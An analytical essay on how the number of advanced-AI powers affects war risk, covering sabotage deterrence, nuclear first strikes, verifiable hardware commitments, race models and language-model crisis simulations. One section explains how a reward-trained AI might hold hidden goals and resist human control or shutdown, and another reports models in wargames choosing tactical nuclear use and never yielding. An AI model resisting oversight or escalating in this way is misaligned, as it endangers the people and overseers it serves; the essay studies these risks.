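2. AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, so the state can credibly threaten to stop the rival.
3. Each side knows this and holds back from a bid for dominance.

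*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible sabotage that escalates from cyberattacks and the corruption of a rival's models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. States have sabotaged nuclear programmes in similar ways. Allied agents and aircraft attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied Nazi Germany's nuclear programme with heavy water, and the United States and Israel damaged Iranian centrifuges with a computer worm. Neither case is a precedent for attacking a nuclear power, because Germany was already at war with the Allies and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

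Critics have attacked every step. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, step 1 requires China to expect that it would lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Policymakers who dismissed it would not attack, but their rivals would not be deterred either.

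Step 2 requires a state to see the danger coming and to be able to stop it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies the assumption that outsiders can see some level of progress early enough for an attack to prevent smarter-than-human AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* doubts that rivals could observe the progress they mean to deter. A missile test is hard to hide, but a data centre using a better training method may look no different from outside.

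Step 3 is difficult because the available threats may be too weak or too dangerous. If developers learn to defend themselves against cyberattacks, only physical attacks remain. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think deterrence would then be unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival to stop apparently harmless research. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

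Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone adopts it as policy, and that governments can only change how stable it is. This is a good answer to critics who simply dislike the threat, but it does not show that states could see enough of a rival's AI work, or strike precisely enough, for the threat to keep the peace.

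Some alternatives avoid the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* relies on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter whatever a rival develops. A state that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to prevent it by force.

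More holders would make an attack less useful. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of stopping any one rival's project would have only about a 41 per cent chance of stopping all four rivals and keeping its monopoly. A state that sabotaged one rival would also fall further behind the others. On the other hand, five holders form ten pairs in which one might attack the other. A victim of covert sabotage would have four suspects, and the threat of retaliation deters poorly when the victim cannot tell whom to punish.

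### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are one of the best explanations for the peace between the superpowers, so the greatest danger from AI may be that it makes these weapons less effective as a deterrent. Some writers fear that a state could use AI to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, take over the systems that command them, or shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike.

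Fearon's chapter argues that countermeasures would hold. To escape retaliation, a state would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

A first strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same moment. Thousands of things must work, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. If the strike had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them would work only 37 per cent of the time. Even if each step worked 99.99 per cent of the time, the strike would have roughly a one in ten chance of failing. The defender can add decoys more cheaply than the attacker can tell them from real weapons, and can move its forces at random, so that no amount of intelligence can predict where they will go.

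A perfect defence has similar problems. An enemy can fire more missiles, use ones that change course, or switch to weapons other than missiles. Fearon asks why smugglers could not bring in small nuclear bombs, since they already bring drugs into countries that try hard to stop them. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it feared American missile defences.

If Fearon is right, greater wealth and better conventional weapons would not let an AI leader conquer a nuclear power. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it very dangerous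 to invade.

The argument is strongest against a confident, planned attack. Fearon concedes that AI could weaken a rival's deterrent before the rival has adapted, and that countermeasures could lead to an expensive and risky arms race. One of his countermeasures is to cut command systems off from outside networks, but a worm damaged Iran's centrifuges even though the plant had no internet connection. The worm probably got in on a portable drive.

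Fear of a first strike could be dangerous even if the strike would fail. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Rendall and colleagues add that a state afraid of losing its weapons might launch them early or let a machine decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, called Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed. Rendall and colleagues also object to Fearon's doubts about whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence, arguing that a threat that is hard to conceive of can still be probable.

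Extra nuclear powers make a first strike less attractive. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of disarming any one rival has only a 66 per cent chance of disarming four, and if it attacks just one, it leaves itself exposed to the rest. But each power then has to keep enough weapons to survive an attack by several others together, so the arms burden could rise even as a deliberate attack becomes less likely.

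### Promises that outlast a shift in power

In the earlier example of preventive war, the rising state could not bind itself to be generous later. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI might let states make binding commitments. If it did, it would remove one of the main causes of war.

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles. First, a promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed. Suppose a government would lose 10 units of reputation by breaking a public promise but gain 100 units of benefit by dominating its rivals. An aggressive government would make the same promise as a peaceful one and break it later, so rivals could not use the promise to tell the two apart. Second, governments change. A sincere president cannot guarantee what a successor will do, or even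 that great power will not change the president's own ambitions.

However, complete reassurance may be unnecessary. A rival may doubt that AI can bring decisive dominance, that the United States will achieve it, and that the United States would use it to destroy other states. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 30, 50 and 40 per cent. It then sees a 6 per cent chance of being destroyed. If visible American restraint lowers the last estimate from 40 to 20 per cent, the overall chance falls to 3 per cent. That would be enough to prevent an attack if the rival would tolerate a 5 per cent risk.

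Patell and Guest distinguish signals that leave a state worse off if it breaks a promise from what they call foreclosure guarantees, which remove the option of breaking it. Their possible measures include writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the instructions that govern an AI's behaviour. A government that can rewrite those instructions can also remove the promise, so rivals would want a way to check that the instructions had not changed.

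Hardware might help AI holders enforce agreements with each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a security processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for, or block uses that an agreement prohibits. Rivals would worry that whoever designed the processor had left a secret way in. One solution is to fit each chip with two processors, one made by each bloc, and shut the chip down if their outputs differ, so that neither bloc has to trust the other's product.

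Aarne and Petrie say that this arrangement is most feasible with few blocs, ideally two. In their example, a second processor might raise the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of the chip. At that rate, five mutually suspicious blocs would raise it to 25 per cent. Countries outside the two blocs could also rely on the design, but only if they believed the blocs would not conspire against them.

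Inspectors would also have to check the factories. If they test one device in every thousand, they have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices. Those odds might deter a large fraud, but a thief who wants a single powerful model may need to compromise only one device.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) explains why verification becomes harder as AI spreads. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. Running it takes only a few, and once a model exists, its owner can't prove that every copy is gone. Better methods also reduce the number of chips that training requires, by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a run that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 1,200 in four years, and at the high end about 1,700 in one year.

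Barnett thinks a few states that refuse inspection might be manageable, but they could defeat the agreement if they had enough unmonitored chips. The number of great powers matters less here than the number of places where someone could train a dangerous model. Two rivals could verify each other's conduct perfectly and still worry about a third country.

In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control is poorly suited to AI because civilian and military systems are so alike. Inspectors who saw enough to check compliance would also see military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and firms that would require military AI to be visibly different from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware. A cartel is easier to hold together when it has few members.

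An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows rivals looking for terms and struggling with how to measure capability. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only with adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring this by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. He also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

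The two firms share a government that could enforce an agreement between them, so the exchange is weak evidence about whether states could keep one under anarchy. It does suggest that even willing rivals may find it hard to agree on what to count. American and Soviet negotiators also disagreed over definitions, but they could count missile launchers.

### Losing control of the AI itself

Advanced AI might have aims of its own, which a battleship did not, and might take power from every side. Nothing in the record of great-power war matches that risk. The nearest precedent is perhaps armies that overthrew the governments they served, but soldiers are people, with needs and loyalties that rulers understand.

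Rendall and colleagues explain how this could happen. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they want, without knowing why the AI behaves that way. A system with quite different goals could earn the same rewards, then act on those goals once in use. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a very capable AI could resist human control even if it had no hostility to people. How likely this is remains disputed. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large threat to humanity's existence or that they pose none.

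The danger of losing control of AI gives rival states a reason to cooperate, much as the danger of nuclear war led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a direct line between their capitals after the Cuban missile crisis. But a government that thinks defeat by its rival would be as bad as losing control may accept the risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that a state might also sabotage a rival's project because it feared the AI more than the rival.

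It is also unclear how anyone would deter such an AI. Nuclear deterrence threatens a government's cities, forces and survival. An AI with copies in many countries has no capital city, and bombing the data centres it uses would hurt their owners. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky argued in September 2026 that deterrence theory fits AI systems badly.

The number of holders matters because the least careful one may decide the outcome for all. Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe and running it. If the holders judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 19 per cent with two holders and 41 per cent with five. Extra holders could help only if the careful ones had AI good enough to contain the careless one's mistake.

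### How the number of competitors affects a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of race in *Racing to the precipice* (2016).

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
2. Each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
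3. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
4. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

The safety that teams choose depends on what they know. In each case below, it cannot exceed 1.

- If they know nobody's capability, even their own, each chooses *μ* ÷ (*ne*).
- If each knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses *c* ÷ (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)).
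- If they know everyone's, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With any more safety, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

The table gives the probability of disaster when *μ* is 1 and *e* is 0.5, so that a rival's safe victory is worth half as much as one's own.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
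| Only their own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make disaster more likely in every row. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that information generally increases the danger too. A team that knows it is behind can win only by taking more risk, which pushes the teams just ahead of it to do the same. In this example, however, the danger falls again when teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own. If capability matters twice as much (*μ* = 2), the last effect reverses. With two teams, the risk is then 19 per cent when each knows only its own capability and 23 per cent when each also knows its rival's.

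The level of enmity can even change how the number of teams affects the risk. With *μ* again at 1 and *e* at only 0.05, the risk of disaster is 37 per cent with two teams and 31 per cent with five, if each team knows only its own capability. The teams hardly mind losing, so they have little reason to cut safety, and a larger group is more likely to include a very capable team that can win safely.

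The result on information conflicts with the case for openness. Inspections can prevent a war by showing each side what the other can do, but they might also show the side in second place exactly how much safety it has to give up to win. Openness is therefore safer if it comes with an agreement to slow down.

Later models qualify the result. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous, as in the last row of the table. In that model, spending on safety can also increase overall risk, because a developer that feels safer releases less mature systems sooner.

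Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether states have to race at all. They set out the usual argument as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither of two states races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. They object that this leaves out the harm racing does to the racer. Suppose the added danger lowers the payoff for racing alone to 2.5 and each state's payoff when both race to 1. Each state then prefers to hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

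That confidence is harder to reach in a larger group. If one racer is enough to make restraint fail, a state with four rivals needs each of them to be about 90 per cent likely to hold back, assuming they decide independently. If it has only one rival, 67 per cent is enough.

RAND has also published a model of the choice to accelerate, which weighs the gain from being first against the risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also accounts for dangers that accumulate and affect everyone, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. All these results depend on how much the players expect to lose in a disaster, and governments disagree about that far more than about the effects of a nuclear war.

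### Language models in simulated crises

If governments came to rely on AI for advice in a crisis, its habits could affect whether they fought. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn a model announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

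At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model surrendered or fully gave way to its opponent. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply.

An earlier experiment with more players, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), tested five models. In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. All five models tended to escalate, even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

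This is weak evidence about real crises. The 21 games involved only three models, and each model has the same tendencies in every game, so the games are not independent cases. The models had nothing at stake and were trained on a great deal of writing in which crises end dramatically. Small changes in the rules also affected the results. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested. Real leaders have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a game in which such weapons are used 95 per cent of the time is missing something that restrains people.

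The experiments also don't show whether having more players is more dangerous. Payne's games had two sides and Rivera's had eight, but the models, scenarios and options also differed. A useful test would give the same models the same crisis and change only the number of countries.

### The effect of more holders on each cause

| Cause of war or disaster | What AI changes | Effect of more holders |
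|---|---|---|
| Misjudged strength | Capability is harder to count, but monitoring may improve | More rivals and coalitions to assess; caution may offset the extra mistakes |
| Fast shifts in power | Rapid self-improvement, or fear of it, could tempt a state to attack early | Each attack gains less, but more states could attack and blame is harder to assign |
| Failure of nuclear deterrence | A first strike may look easier; countermeasures would probably hold | A planned strike is less attractive, but each state may need more weapons |
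| Promises that rivals cannot trust | Hardware and inspection might make some promises credible | Worse: shared designs cost more and one hold-out can undo an agreement |
| Loss of control over AI | New, with no counterpart among earlier great powers | Usually worse: more chances of a careless mistake and more pressure to cut safety |
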